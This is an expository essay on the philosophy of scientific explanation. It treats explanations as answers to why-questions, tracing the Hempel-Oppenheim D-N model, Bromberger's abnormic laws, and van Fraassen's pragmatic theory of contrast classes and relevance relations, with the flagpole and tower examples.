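# Explanations as answers to why-questions, and how the explanandum decides what explains an outcome

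## What does it mean to call an explanation an answer?

Many philosophers of science hold that an explanation is an answer to a question, typically a why-question. They call this the erotetic view, after the Greek word for a question. On this view, we can't judge an explanation until we have settled what the person who asked for it wanted to know. To turn the view into a theory, philosophers have to say what a why-question is and which replies count as answers to it, and they have argued about both since the 1960s.

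A car spends a freezing night outdoors. In the morning, its owner finds that the radiator has cracked and asks why. A neighbour replies that the temperature fell to 10°F (about −12°C) and the cooling system had no antifreeze. The *explanandum*, the fact that needs explaining, is that the radiator cracked overnight. The *explanans* is whatever someone offers to explain that fact, in this case the frost and the missing antifreeze.

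People often name an explanandum with a bare noun, as when they ask for an explanation of the tides or the aurora borealis. Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), warned that such a request has a clear meaning only if one can restate it as "why is it the case that p?", where "p" is a full statement. The aurora appears mostly in high northern latitudes, and only intermittently. It is brightest and most frequent when sunspots peak, every eleven years, and its light has the spectral lines of rare atmospheric gases. Each of these facts is a separate explanandum, and an account of the spectral lines may not explain the latitudes.

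### Sentences, questions and answers

The exchange beside the car involves four things that are easy to confuse: the sentence "Why did the radiator crack?", the question it expresses, the neighbour's answer, and the neighbour's act of explaining. *The Logic of Questions and Answers* (1976), by Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel, treats a question as an abstract object that a sentence expresses, much as a declarative sentence expresses a proposition. A French driver can put the same question in other words, and one English sentence can express different questions on different occasions. The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger pointed out in 1962 that the act of explaining has an endpoint, so a teacher whom the bell cuts off halfway was explaining something but has not explained it. The erotetic view is about the answer, which can be correct even when the person giving it mumbles.

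Belnap and Steel's logic begins with questions simpler than "why". They call a reply a *direct answer* if it "completely, but just completely, answers the question". "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" has exactly two direct answers: there was a quorum, or there was none. A which-question can have any number of direct answers, and some can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* gives the example "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" "Jimmy Carter was" and "Gerald Ford was" are both direct answers, although only the first is true. "Someone over three inches tall was President" is true but isn't a direct answer, because it doesn't identify the President.

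A question's *presupposition* is whatever must be true for the question to have a true direct answer. The question about the quorum presupposes that the meeting took place, and the question about the President presupposes that the country had exactly one in 1978. On Belnap and Steel's account, someone who replies "there was no meeting" has corrected the question rather than answered it, though the reply may well be true. These definitions are technical, and other logicians define an answer differently. Pavel Tichý counted only the bare names "Jimmy Carter" and "Gerald Ford" as answers, the first of them correct, while David Braun would count even the reply about a person over three inches tall.

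With questions of this sort, anyone who knows the language knows what an answer has to look like: "who" calls for a person, "where" for a place. Matti Sintonen, in *Explanation*, writes "Who authorized the arms deal?" as (?x)(x authorized the arms deal). Every direct answer puts a name in the place of x, and the presupposition is simply that there is such an x. He then tries the same notation on the radiator:

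(?p)(the radiator cracked because p)

The formula is easy to write down but not very useful, because p ranges over causes or reasons and the meaning of "why" doesn't determine which ones are candidates. A mechanic who knows the half-dozen ways in which radiators crack has in effect a which-question and only needs to pick one. The ancients who asked why the equinoxes precess had no such list. The presupposition is also a problem, since by analogy it should be that the thing happened because of some p. That is surely true of the radiator, but it may be false of a uranium atom that has just split, and finding out requires physics rather than a study of the word "why".

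### The deductive-nomological model

If explanations are answers to why-questions, we need an account of what makes an answer correct. The most influential attempt came from Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *The Logic of Explanation*. Their opening sentence lists answering "why?", and not only "what?", among the foremost aims of rational inquiry. Their first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury column drops briefly, then rises quickly. The heat reaches the glass tube first, so the tube expands and the mercury sinks into the extra room. The heat then reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass.

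In that account Hempel and Oppenheim find statements of two kinds. Some describe particular conditions, for instance that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury and that it went into hot water. Others are general laws about heat and expansion. The explanation is an argument that runs from both to the explanandum:

- C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (statements of particular conditions)
- L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (general laws)
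- therefore E (the statement that describes what happened)

Hempel later named this the *deductive-nomological* or D-N model, "nomological" meaning that it relies on laws. A sound explanation has to meet four conditions. E must follow logically from the explanans. The explanans must contain laws that the derivation needs. The explanans must be testable by experiment or observation. And its statements must be true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only strong evidence instead of truth. They decided against it because an account could then be a correct explanation at one stage of science and stop being one when new evidence came in. They thought it more natural to say that such an account had never been correct.

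The neighbour by the car mentioned no law. Wesley Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a history of the debate, describes how Hempel and his critic Michael Scriven disagreed over this sort of reply. Hempel thought the reply was an abbreviation that left out what was obvious, and that the full version would include the law that water expands when it freezes. Scriven thought the reply was already complete. In his view, the law justifies the answer but isn't part of it, and a speaker produces the law if a listener doubts the answer.

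Hempel and Oppenheim say that to ask why a phenomenon happens is to ask according to what laws, and by virtue of what conditions, it happens. They apply this reading to every case, and the question plays no further part in their analysis, which relates an explanans only to the explanandum sentence E. The analysis leaves out who is asking, what that person already knows, and what might have happened instead. Sintonen remarks that the 1948 paper starts with why-questions but includes the interrogative idea in neither the notion under analysis nor the analysis itself. This was deliberate. Salmon explains that the logical empiricists built their definitions from the form and meaning of sentences and avoided pragmatics, the study of how speakers use sentences in context.

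Sintonen also argues that Hempel's account kept needing technical repairs because it left out the question. In one of Hempel's own examples, the philosopher John Dewey, washing up, noticed that soap bubbles swelled from under the rims of hot tumblers he had just turned upside down on a plate, and then shrank back. The argument "the bubbles first expanded and then receded, therefore the bubbles first expanded" is valid, but it does not explain why they expanded. Hempel excludes it because the derivation needs no law. Sintonen thinks there is a simpler reason, namely that the argument gives the questioner only something they already knew. Jaegwon Kim later proposed splitting the statement of conditions into its conjuncts and requiring that the explanandum sentence E entail none of them. Hempel welcomed the device but wanted a reason for it other than that it blocked bad cases. Sintonen finds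 one in the interrogative view, since whoever asks why E already accepts E and so learns nothing from a premise that E entails.

Prior knowledge does not fully account for the problem, though. Someone who watched the bubbles swell and then looked away would learn from the bad answer that they had shrunk again, but still wouldn't know why they swelled. Sintonen therefore requires an answer to give new information and also independent grounds for expecting E, which is close to what the D-N model originally required.

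### Asking why it is so and asking why one should believe it

In the 1965 essay, Hempel stated the starting point more explicitly: "A scientific explanation may be regarded as an answer to a why-question." His examples range from why the planets move in ellipses to why Hitler went to war against Russia. He also noted that many why-questions do not call for an explanation.

Suppose the owner of the car telephones a garage and says that the radiator has cracked. "Why has it cracked?" says the mechanic. The mechanic may be asking what caused the crack, in which case the answer is the frost. But the mechanic may doubt the diagnosis and want to know why the owner thinks so, and then the right reply is that there is a puddle of coolant under the car. The puddle is excellent evidence for the crack but doesn't explain it, because the crack caused the puddle.

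The first of the mechanic's possible questions is *explanation-seeking*. The second is *evidence-seeking*, which Hempel called "reason-seeking" or "epistemic". His examples are asking "why?" in response to a forecast that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic, or to the opinion that Plato would have disliked Stravinsky. Someone who wants an explanation normally takes it for granted that the radiator cracked, whereas for someone who wants evidence, that is still in question. Hempel thought "Why should one believe that p?" was a more accurate wording of the evidence-seeking question.

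Hempel also held that an adequate answer to the explanation-seeking question "why p?" must be a potential answer to the question of what grounds there are for believing p. This fits the D-N model well, because if the laws and conditions entail p, anyone who knew them had every reason to expect p.

However, a reason to believe that something happens need not explain why it happens, as the puddle shows. Salmon's history includes the standard example of a barometer and a storm. If it were a law that a storm follows whenever a barometer falls sharply, one could derive from that law and this morning's reading that there will be a storm, and the derivation would satisfy the D-N model. It would be a good reason to believe that a storm is coming, but it would not explain the storm, because falling air pressure in the region causes both the storm and the reading. Hempel distinguished the two questions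 clearly enough, but nothing in his conditions prevents an answer to one from counting as an answer to the other.

### Bromberger: questions that arise from broken rules

Bromberger set out to give the question a real part in the theory. His 1962 paper starts from two things he did not know: the height of Kilimanjaro and why tea kettles hum just before the water boils. He could list possible answers for the height, since it had to be some number of feet between 100 and 30,000. But he could rule out every explanation of the hum that occurred to him, even though he knew that the right one had to mention something that happens whenever water is about to boil and that can set the air vibrating at the right pitch.

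Bromberger called this second condition a *p-predicament*. A person is in one when they believe the question has a right answer, but every answer they can think of faces a decisive objection. Nobody can be in a p-predicament over a yes/no question, because they can already think of both answers. This accounts for why we can tell someone how high Kilimanjaro is, but it would be odd to say that we had explained it to them. On Bromberger's account, to explain is to know the right answer and to supply the facts and instruction that get someone else out of a p-predicament, or out of the related predicament in which they cannot conceive of the right answer. Salmon admires the analysis but observes that it takes for granted the notion of a right answer, which Hempel and Oppenheim had been trying to define.

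In *Why-Questions* (1966), Bromberger tried to define the why-question. He takes it to consist of the word "why" and an inner yes/no question, and to presuppose that the answer to the inner question is yes. "Why did this gas expand?" contains "Did this gas expand?", and if the gas did not expand, the why-question has no correct answer. Bromberger also believed that sentences with "why" differ syntactically from those with "who" or "which". *Bromberger on the Syntax of Why-Interrogatives* argues that his evidence does not establish this, but his point about presupposition does not depend on it.

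Bromberger's more original idea concerns when people ask why. He says they do so when they accept that something is so, see it as a departure from a general rule, and think there is something general to say about when such departures occur. In an example of Hempel's, ice floats in a beaker of water. Since part of the ice sticks out above the surface, one might expect the water level to rise as the ice melts, but it stays the same because the ice displaces exactly its own weight of water and melts into that same weight. Hempel's derivation of this result does not use the mistaken expectation, which in Bromberger's theory is what prompts the question.

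This leads Bromberger to reject some replies that would count as explanations under the D-N model. If someone asks why a particular live oak has kept its leaves through the winter, a botanist may say that all live oaks do. That reply subsumes the tree under a law, but Bromberger does not count it as an answer. The question suggested that this tree was unusual, and the botanist has denied it, just as one denies that there was a meeting.

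The theory needs laws that record both a rule and its exceptions. Bromberger calls them *abnormic* laws, and the word to look for in them is "unless": no rubber band is brittle unless it is very old or very cold. In the simplest case such a law has the form

∀x(Fx → (Ex ↔ (A₁x ∨ … ∨ Aₙx)))

so that among things of kind F, the exceptional feature E turns up in the listed circumstances A₁ to Aₙ and only there. Strike out the "unless" clause and what remains is a general rule, "no rubber band is brittle", which is false. The abnormic law is the *completion* of that rule.

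The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through the case of the gas. The false rule is that no gas expands. The law that completes it reads: no gas expands unless its pressure falls at constant temperature, or its temperature rises at constant pressure, or its absolute temperature goes up by a larger factor than its pressure, or its pressure goes down by a larger factor than its absolute temperature. Suppose that this sample grew hotter at constant pressure. Two arguments are then available:

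- This is a sample of gas; its temperature rose at constant pressure; no gas expands unless (the four circumstances); therefore it expanded.
- This is a sample of gas; no gas expands; therefore it did not expand.

The argument from the true law is a proper D-N explanation. The argument from the false rule reaches the opposite conclusion, and would also have been a proper D-N explanation if the rule had been true. The correct answer to "why did it expand?" is that the sample's temperature rose at constant pressure, because this premise turns the wrong prediction into the right result. The fact that the sample is a gas is not part of the answer, because it appears in both arguments. A further condition excludes rules that are narrower than necessary. A rule is the wrong one to use if we could drop a clause from its "if" part and still complete it with a true abnormic law.

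Bromberger's definition improves on the 1948 account because it identifies which premises the questioner was missing, whereas a D-N argument treats all its premises alike. It also rules out some explanations that run backwards. One can calculate a pendulum's period from its length, or its length from its period, and the D-N model accepts both calculations as explanations. But "no pendulum has a string of this length unless it swings with this period" is false, since a pendulum that hangs still can have the same string, so under Bromberger's definition the period does not count as the reason for the length.

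Bromberger tried the theory on a harder case, related to his well-known example of a flagpole whose height one can calculate from its shadow. A straight pole stands upright and is 40 feet high. A taut 50-foot wire runs from its top to a point on the ground 30 feet from its base. The pole's height follows from these two lengths by the Pythagorean theorem, yet nobody would accept the wire as the reason why the pole is 40 feet high. The wire isn't the reason under Bromberger's theory either, because that would require a law that no upright pole is 40 feet high unless it has such a wire attached, and there are poles of that height without wires.

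Paul Teller, in *On Why-Questions* (1974), got around this defence with a wire that does not have to exist. His reply is that the pole is 40 feet high because, *if* a 50-foot wire were stretched taut from its top to the ground, the wire would touch the ground 30 feet from the base. That is true of every upright 40-foot pole and of no other upright pole. So the corresponding law with "unless" is true, and Teller argues that Bromberger's definition has to accept this reply as correct, although it is as bad as the original one.

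Banning answers about what would happen if something else happened would exclude many respectable answers, since these often cite dispositions (the window broke because the glass was brittle). The ban would also not be enough, because Teller has a general method for converting counterexamples to the D-N model into counterexamples to Bromberger's account. The method works because an abnormic law rewritten in certain logically equivalent ways must still count as an abnormic law, so a bad answer can qualify under the rewritten version.

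Salmon concludes that the criticism succeeds and that Bromberger's theory, which left statistical explanation aside, fails even for the deductive cases it was meant for. He still credits Bromberger with noticing that bringing a fact under a law is not enough, and that an explanation has to cite something that made a difference to whether the fact occurred. The hypothetical wire makes no difference to the pole, but Bromberger's definition could not rule it out, since it put no limit on the kind of fact that may follow "because". Bas van Fraassen later left that limit to the context of the question.

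## What does a why-question ask for?

Bromberger hoped that the right kind of law would pick out the right answer. Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, uses the question to do this instead. He suspects that Bromberger needed laws with "unless" only because he had overlooked the unstated "rather than" in why-questions and then had to compensate in his account of the answers. Once we state the question fully, the answer can be an ordinary piece of information.

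A piece of information is an explanation only in relation to a question. Van Fraassen compares this to the way a woman is a daughter only in relation to her parents. "The temperature fell to 10°F last night" reports the weather, and it becomes an explanation when somebody asks why the radiator cracked. Hempel had treated explanation as a relation between a theory and a fact. Van Fraassen adds a third term, the context in which someone asks the question, and most of his theory is about what that context supplies.

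### Topic, contrast class and relevance relation

His working example is "Why is this conductor warped?" The conductor could be a metal bar in a power station, two metres long and half a kilogram in mass. If a short circuit briefly sends a million amperes through it, the Earth's magnetic field pushes the bar sideways with a force of about 100 newtons, some twenty times its weight, and the bar bends.

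To know what someone is asking about this bar, we need three things from the context:

- the *topic* P, which is the fact the question is about (the conductor is warped);
- the *contrast class* X, a set of alternatives that includes the topic;
- the *relevance relation* R, which is the kind of reason the questioner wants.

Van Fraassen identifies a why-question with the triple Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩, where P is the topic, X is the contrast class and R is the relevance relation. Two people who use the same sentence with a different X or R in mind are asking different questions.

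Suppose an engineer wants to know why this conductor is warped rather than the one beside it. The contrast class X then contains "this conductor is warped" and "that conductor is warped". "A million amperes went through it" is a good reply if the other conductor carried no current, but useless if the surge went through both. If another engineer wants to know why the conductor is warped rather than still straight, the surge is a good reply whether or not the other conductor carried it too.

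Speakers rarely spell out X. Jonathan Shaheen (2010), in *Relevance-Based Partition Semantics for Why-Questions*, a logic thesis that builds on the theory, recommends thinking of X as the possible answers to another question that the topic answers. "The shadow is ten feet long" answers "How long is the shadow?", which makes the alternatives other lengths. It also answers "What is ten feet long?", which makes the alternatives other things, such as a line or a tape measure. The engineers' two contrast classes likewise come from "Which conductor is warped?" and "What shape is the conductor in?"

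R can vary even when P and X stay the same. Someone who asks why the bar is warped rather than straight may want the events that led up to the warping, such as a person closing the wrong switch or moisture condensing inside it. Someone who already knows about those events is more likely asking for the standing conditions that allowed them to bend a bar, and the answer is the magnetic field. A visitor who thinks the bend is part of the design may be asking what purpose it serves. Biologists often meet this ambiguity. If someone asks why blood circulates, one can answer that the heart pumps it or that it carries oxygen to the tissues.

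At this stage R sorts replies only by kind. If the questioner wants to hear about earlier events, "a witch cast a spell on it" is the right kind of reply, and we deal with its obvious fault later, when we evaluate it. R also applies to the topic and the contrast class together, since a questioner might want circumstances when asking why Adam ate the apple rather than a pear, but motives when asking why he ate it rather than refusing it.

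In a passage that Shaheen quotes with approval, van Fraassen argues that even an omniscient being would not have one complete explanation of the warped bar, with the answers to all these questions as its parts. Peter Railton called such an explanation an ideal explanatory text. If the being had no particular interests, no why-question would arise for it. If it did have interests, its questions would depend on context as much as ours do. It would have all the information needed to answer any question, but that information is not yet an explanation. Railton's defenders could reply that by a complete explanation they meant a stock of information from which one can answer every why-question about the bar. The two sides would then agree about the information and disagree over whether to call it an explanation before anyone has asked a why-question.

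R must also distinguish between statements that are always true together. Each element has its own atomic structure and its own spectrum, so within atomic physics a sample has the structure of sodium exactly when it has the spectrum of sodium. Yet the structure may answer a question about the sample when the spectrum does not. Logicians often identify a proposition with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. If only physically possible worlds count, the two statements express the same proposition, and R could not hold for one without the other.

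Van Fraassen is inclined to give up the identification. He points to logics that also consider which fact makes a statement true. "Either it is raining or it isn't" and "either it is snowing or it isn't" are true in all circumstances, but on a wet day in June the rain makes the first true and the absence of snow makes the second true. R can then require facts of a certain sort, such as facts about atomic structure.

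Van Fraassen's theory helps exclude Teller's hypothetical wire, which Bromberger's definition could not keep out, because a statement about the wire is an answer only if it bears the relevance relation R to the topic and contrast class. What counts as an answer therefore depends heavily on R, and critics have charged that van Fraassen puts no limits on it, especially since he tells a story in which the length of a shadow explains the height of a tower.

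### What counts as a direct answer

Written out in full, an answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Van Fraassen calls A the *core* of the answer. If P₁, P₂ and so on are the other members of X, the direct answer is the proposition

P ∧ ¬P₁ ∧ ¬P₂ ∧ … ∧ A

where A must bear R to the pair ⟨P, X⟩. In words: the topic is true, its rivals are false, and A is true.

Van Fraassen holds that in the answer "P because A", the word "because" signals only that A is relevant to the question, not that A caused P or that P would not have happened without A. Suppose that someone asks him why he got up at seven. If he takes this as a question about the events that led up to his getting up, he replies that he got up because the milkman's clatter woke him. If he thinks the question is about his motive, he says that he had no real reason, and that the clatter had woken him and he got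 up from force of habit. He mentions the noise both times, but in the second reply he doesn't say "because", since a noise isn't a motive.

It follows that an irrelevant reply is no answer at all, rather than a false one. Van Fraassen describes this as a matter of regimentation. One could instead add "A is relevant" to the answer as a further conjunct, which would make irrelevant replies false. He thinks the resulting theory would fit what people ask and answer equally well.

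In conversation, people don't usually state the whole conjunction. The neighbour beside the car mentioned only the frost and the missing antifreeze, which are the core A. A does not by itself imply that the radiator cracked. But the owner already accepts that it cracked and didn't stay whole, and A together with what the owner accepts implies the full direct answer. Van Fraassen calls such a reply a *relatively complete* answer.

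The direct answers to a given why-question differ only in A, so we can read its presuppositions off the formula:

- (a) the topic is true;
- (b) every other member of the contrast class is false;
- (c) at least one proposition that bears R to the topic and contrast class is true.

Together, (a) and (b) make up the *central presupposition*. Bromberger already had (a), but other philosophers have disputed both of the additions.

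Alternatives are not always incompatible, which is a problem for (b). A sample can't burn both green and yellow all over, but several people can go to the same party, and we may still ask why John went. Burning methane gives off water vapour as well as carbon dioxide. If someone asks why it produced carbon dioxide rather than some other gas, water vapour is one of those other gases, so by (b) the question has no true direct answer. Shaheen concludes that van Fraassen's alternatives exclude one another only because of the examples van Fraassen happened to choose, and notes that in 1991 Charles Cross recommended revising (b). A defender of (b) can reply that the context should keep water vapour out of X. That saves (b), but then the wording "rather than some other gas" is a poor guide to what X contains.

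Shaheen reports that Jaakko Hintikka and Ilpo Halonen deny that why-questions presuppose (c), and that they end up with one notion of an answer for why-questions and another for all other questions. Keeping (c) avoids this split and lets us say that a question about a real fact can be a bad question.

### When a why-question arises

People discussing a question share a body of accepted theory and factual information, which van Fraassen calls K. A why-question *arises* in their context if and only if K implies the central presupposition and does not imply that any presupposition is false.

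The definition requires the engineers to accept already that the bar is warped and that the alternatives are false. They don't have to accept that a relevant reason exists, or know what it is. K only has to be consistent with there being such a reason, because people usually ask when K doesn't contain the answer.

K may also be wrong. In 1750 a chemist could ask why charcoal contains so much phlogiston, the substance then thought to escape from burning things. The question arose for him even though phlogiston doesn't exist, and it doesn't arise for a chemist today.

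To reject a question is to deny something it presupposes. If the manufacturer made the bar with that curve, the engineer can reply that it isn't warped. If the surge bent every bar in the station, it makes no sense to ask why this one is warped rather than the others. The visitor's question about what purpose the bend serves satisfies (a) and (b), since the bar is bent and not straight. But (c) fails, because the engineers' K implies that the bend has no purpose. The visitor can still ask what events led to the bar being bent rather than straight.

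Physicists have rejected several why-questions because of (c). Aristotelians asked Galileo's followers why a body keeps its velocity when no force acts on it. For an Aristotelian, motion needs a mover, so there had to be a reason. In the new physics, only a change of velocity needs a cause, so the question doesn't arise. Renato Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, gives the modern case of radioactive decay, where physics gives the probability of decay for uranium atoms in general but can't explain why a particular atom decayed now and not later. If physicists believe the theory is complete, they will say there is no such reason.

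Scientists who cannot answer a why-question may still accept it as legitimate, or they may reject it. Newton explained the tides and the orbits of the planets by gravity, but said he had not been able to discover what causes gravity. According to Cani, Newton and his contemporaries took this to mean that his theory did not fully explain gravitational phenomena. In van Fraassen's terms, the question of what causes gravity arose for them, because they accepted that bodies attract one another and nothing they accepted ruled out a cause. Newtonian mechanics then became so successful that scientists paid less and less attention to the missing cause, and eventually they regarded the request for one as illegitimate.

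Physicists had stopped expecting to find a cause of gravity, though nobody had discovered that it has none. Einstein's general relativity later gave a deeper account of gravity. So whether a question arises depends on what a community accepts, and the community may be wrong to reject the question.

The contrast class can also affect whether a why-question arises. The disease paresis develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a small share of them. If we ask why John got paresis, rather than his brothers, the answer is that he had syphilis and they did not. If we ask why John got it, rather than all the other people with untreated syphilis, Cani says that the question does not arise, because medical knowledge implies that it can't have an answer. That seems too strong. A doctor may be unable to say what set John apart from the other patients without having a theory that implies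 nothing did. Unless K contains such a theory, the question does arise by van Fraassen's definition but has not been answered yet, like Newton's question about gravity and unlike the one about the uranium atom.

### How good is the answer?

A direct answer can be true and relevant and still be poor. Van Fraassen evaluates an answer by how probable its core A is, how far A favours the topic over its rivals, and how A compares with other possible answers. He says he is less confident in this account of evaluation than in his theory of the question.

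The probability of A is the simplest matter. If K implies that A is false, we discard the answer, as we do with the witch's spell. Otherwise we ask how probable K makes A, and compare that with how probable K makes the cores of the other answers.

Favouring is harder, because whoever asks why the conductor is warped already knows that it is warped. Given that knowledge, the probability of the warping is 1, and no answer can raise it. So we have to judge the answer against a reduced body of information, which van Fraassen calls K(Q). It contains general theories and some particular facts, but not the topic or anything that implies it. He suggests in a note that K(Q) should be compatible with every member of X and with the topic's being false. Perhaps we get K(Q) by changing K as little as possible, though he doesn't know whether that is right.

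What we leave in K(Q) can decide which answer is best. Suppose it includes the magnetic field but not the surge. Then "there was a surge" makes the warping much more probable, while "there is a magnetic field" adds nothing. If K(Q) includes the surge but not the field, the reverse is true. Van Fraassen has no rule for choosing what to include and says he must leave the choice to the context. He adds that the other theories of explanation he discusses depend on this choice just as much, and that their proponents can't say much about it either.

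An answer A rates highest if A and K(Q) together imply the topic and rule out all its rivals. In Shaheen's example, a physics teacher asks why a ball launched at an angle of 35 degrees travelled 154 metres. The class already knows the angle and the law for projectiles without air resistance. The answer is that the ball left at 40 metres per second, which, together with what the class knows, implies a distance of 154 metres (with some rounding) and no other.

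Most answers to why-questions don't guarantee the outcome they explain. For these, Hempel required that the answer make the explanandum highly probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* illustrates this requirement with John Jones, who takes penicillin for a streptococcus infection and recovers. If recovery is very likely with penicillin, the fact that Jones took it explains his recovery. If the probability of recovery with penicillin is below one half, that fact doesn't explain it, even though he recovered. In his first theory, Salmon required only that the answer change the probability of the explanandum, up or down.

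Van Fraassen looks instead at the topic's odds against each rival, which are the probability of the topic divided by the probability of the rival. He says the lowest of these odds should go up, and the number of rivals at those lowest odds should go down.

On this approach an answer can favour the topic even though it makes the topic less probable. His example has 1,000 alternatives, E₁ to E₁₀₀₀, and E₁ is the topic:

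| | Probability before the answer | Probability after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| E₁, the topic | 0.099 | 0.090 |
| E₂ to E₁₀, each | 0.099 | about 0.00091 |
| E₁₁ to E₁₀₀₀, each | about 0.00001 | about 0.00091 |

(*The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, an anthology reprint, has 10/999,000 where the last column needs 910/999,000. With the misprint, the probabilities after the answer add up to only 0.10.)

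Before the answer, E₁ was as probable as nine other candidates, so its lowest odds relative to any rival were 1. Afterwards, E₁ is slightly less probable, but its odds relative to every rival are about 99.

However, the answer also raises the number of rivals at the lowest odds from nine to all 999, which counts against it. The topic's odds against each of the 990 outsiders fall from about 9,800 to 99. The answer still seems to single out E₁, which suggests that the lowest odds matter more than the number of rivals at them. Van Fraassen declines to propose a formula for combining the two.

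The effect also depends on there being more than two alternatives, because with only two, any probability the topic loses goes to its one rival. Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, described a patch of poison ivy that someone sprays with a defoliant. Most of the plants die, but one is still alive, and we ask why. "Because someone sprayed it" passes Salmon's test, since spraying changes the probability that the plant is alive. But spraying raises the probability that the plant is dead, so the answer does not favour the topic on van Fraassen's account, which is the correct result.

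Some answers seem to make no difference until we divide the population. Van Fraassen borrows another case from Cartwright, with invented figures, in which half of all people have heart disease and so do half of all smokers. Learning that Tom smokes therefore leaves the probability that he has heart disease at 1/2. Among people who exercise, however, the rate is 1/8 overall and 1/6 for smokers. Among people who don't, it is 3/4 overall, and every smoker has the disease. The figures imply that three in five smokers exercise, compared with two in five people overall, which hides the effect of smoking. Once we know whether Tom exercises, learning that he smokes raises the probability that he has heart disease, whichever group he is in. Van Fraassen therefore adds a rule that A favours the topic if it does so whichever member of a set of exclusive, exhaustive and explanatorily relevant alternatives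 we add to the background.

### Screening off

An answer that does well by these standards may still lose its value once we hear a better one. A proposition C *screens off* A from the topic P if

Pr(P | C and A) = Pr(P | C)

which means that for someone who knows C, learning A does not change the probability of P.

A certain university admitted women at a lower rate than men. Janet applied and was rejected, and "because she is a woman" looks like an answer to why, even though each department admitted men and women at about the same rate. The overall rates differed because women tended to apply to departments that admitted a smaller share of their applicants. Suppose history admits 20% of its applicants and physics 60%, regardless of sex. If 80 of 100 women apply to history and 20 to physics, 28 women get in. If 20 of 100 men apply to history and 80 to physics, 52 men get in.

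Now suppose that Janet applied to history. Her probability of rejection is 80%, and it stays at 80% when we add that she is a woman. So "Janet applied to history" screens off "Janet is a woman". The reverse does not hold, because the probability of rejection is 72% if we know only that she is a woman, and it rises to 80% when we learn that she applied to history. Van Fraassen concludes that the department is a much more telling answer to the question about Janet. Someone who asks why women as a group do worse is asking a question with a different topic, and will also want to know why so many women apply to departments that reject most applicants.

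We can't reject every answer that another proposition screens off. Suppose we know that Paul murdered Peter, and we ask what physical process killed him. "He received a heavy blow on the head" is a good answer, and it would be no worse if a fact of another kind, such as one about Paul's motives, screened it off, because such a fact isn't the core of an answer to this question. An exact figure for the force of the blow would also screen off "a heavy blow", but that only shows that the vaguer answer was incomplete. If a system passes through a fixed series of states, each of which determines the next, any earlier state can explain the present one, even though each of these answers is screened off by another that is just as good. Van Fraassen settles for the weak rule that if one answer screens off another and the reverse isn't true, the first is better in some respect.

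An engineer may have to choose between an answer that is almost certainly true but favours the topic only slightly, and one that is less likely to be true but would favour it strongly. Van Fraassen gives no formula for weighing an answer's probability against how strongly it favours the topic, and he doubts that it is worth trying to combine the two into one number.

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) describes the proposals of Bromberger, van Fraassen and several later philosophers as "programmatic and informal". This is fair to van Fraassen's evaluation of answers but less fair to his theory of the question, which has exact definitions and for which Shaheen worked out a formal semantics in 2010. The 2025 paper assumes that "why" and "because" communicate relations of dependence, typically causal ones, and derives several familiar features of explanation from that assumption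 and the dynamics of conversation. Van Fraassen did not build dependence into the meaning of "because", and in his theory an answer has to concern causes only if the relevance relation R requires it.

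## Can anything explain anything if the question is chosen freely?

In van Fraassen's theory, the context supplies a relevance relation R, which determines what kind of reason a questioner wants. If a context can supply any relation at all, it seems we could make any fact explain any other by choosing a suitable question. Philosophers have debated this mostly through examples about a flagpole, a tower and the planets.

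### The flagpole and the tower

A flagpole 100 feet high casts a shadow 75 feet long. Light travels in straight lines, so if h is the height of the pole, l the length of the shadow and α the angle of the sun above the horizon, then

l = h / tan α

With the sun at about 53°, tan α is 4/3, so the 100-foot pole casts a 75-foot shadow. That derivation explains the length of the shadow. We can also calculate the height from the shadow, as h = l tan α, but nobody thinks that the pole is 100 feet high because its shadow is 75 feet long. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), which contains his theory of why-questions, van Fraassen says that the shadow could at most explain how we came to know the height. It answers the evidence-seeking question but not the explanation-seeking one.

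In a cosmological case with the same structure, accepted physics implies that distant galaxies are moving away from us if and only if their light is shifted towards the red. The motion explains the red shift, but not the other way round. Since derivations in both directions satisfy the D-N model, something else must account for the asymmetry.

The contrast class doesn't help, because if we ask why the pole is 100 feet high rather than some other height, the shadow and the angle of the sun together rule out every other height. Van Fraassen therefore turns to R, using an idea he finds in Aristotle. Two statements may be equivalent, given what we accept, and still describe different types of factors, as the statements about sodium's structure and spectrum do. Someone who asks how the pole came to be 100 feet high wants to know what produced that height, and the shadow didn't produce it.

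If asymmetries come from what questioners want, a change in what they want should sometimes reverse them. Van Fraassen calls this a crucial test of his account and tells a story to show that the account passes.

A traveller is having tea on the terrace of an old French nobleman, the Chevalier. The shadow of a tower creeps towards them, and the traveller complains that it is so long. The Chevalier explains that he put up the tower in 1930, on the spot where an ancestor of his had greeted Marie Antoinette. She would have been 175 years old that year, so he made it 175 feet high, and the sun and the laws of trigonometry did the rest. That night a housemaid gives the traveller another account. The tower marks the place where the Chevalier killed a maid whom he had loved to distraction. He had vowed that its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, at every sunset, and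 that is why the tower had to be so high. (She then leaves through the wall.)

On the maid's account, the shadow seems to explain the height. According to Cani, the moral is that explanatory asymmetries depend on the contexts in which people ask questions, not on the causal order of the world.

Philip Kitcher, whose reply Cani reports, objects that the shadow explains nothing in the story. The builder's intention to have a shadow of that length explains the height. If a neighbour's poplars had grown up and blocked the evening sun, so that no shadow ever reached the terrace, the Chevalier's vow would still explain why the tower is so high. If the shadow did cover the terrace but the Chevalier had been telling the truth about Marie Antoinette, the shadow would have nothing to do with why he chose 175 feet. So the shadow isn't needed to explain the height, and can't explain it without the builder's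 desire.

Van Fraassen comes close to granting this. Just before he tells the story, he says that the relevance in it shifts from one sort of efficient cause to another, "the second being a person's desires". Both accounts also have the same causal order and differ only in what the Chevalier wanted. In each, he wants something, builds a tower of a certain height to get it, and the tower casts a shadow.

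I think Kitcher's reply defeats the story as an example of reversed explanation, but part of van Fraassen's point survives.

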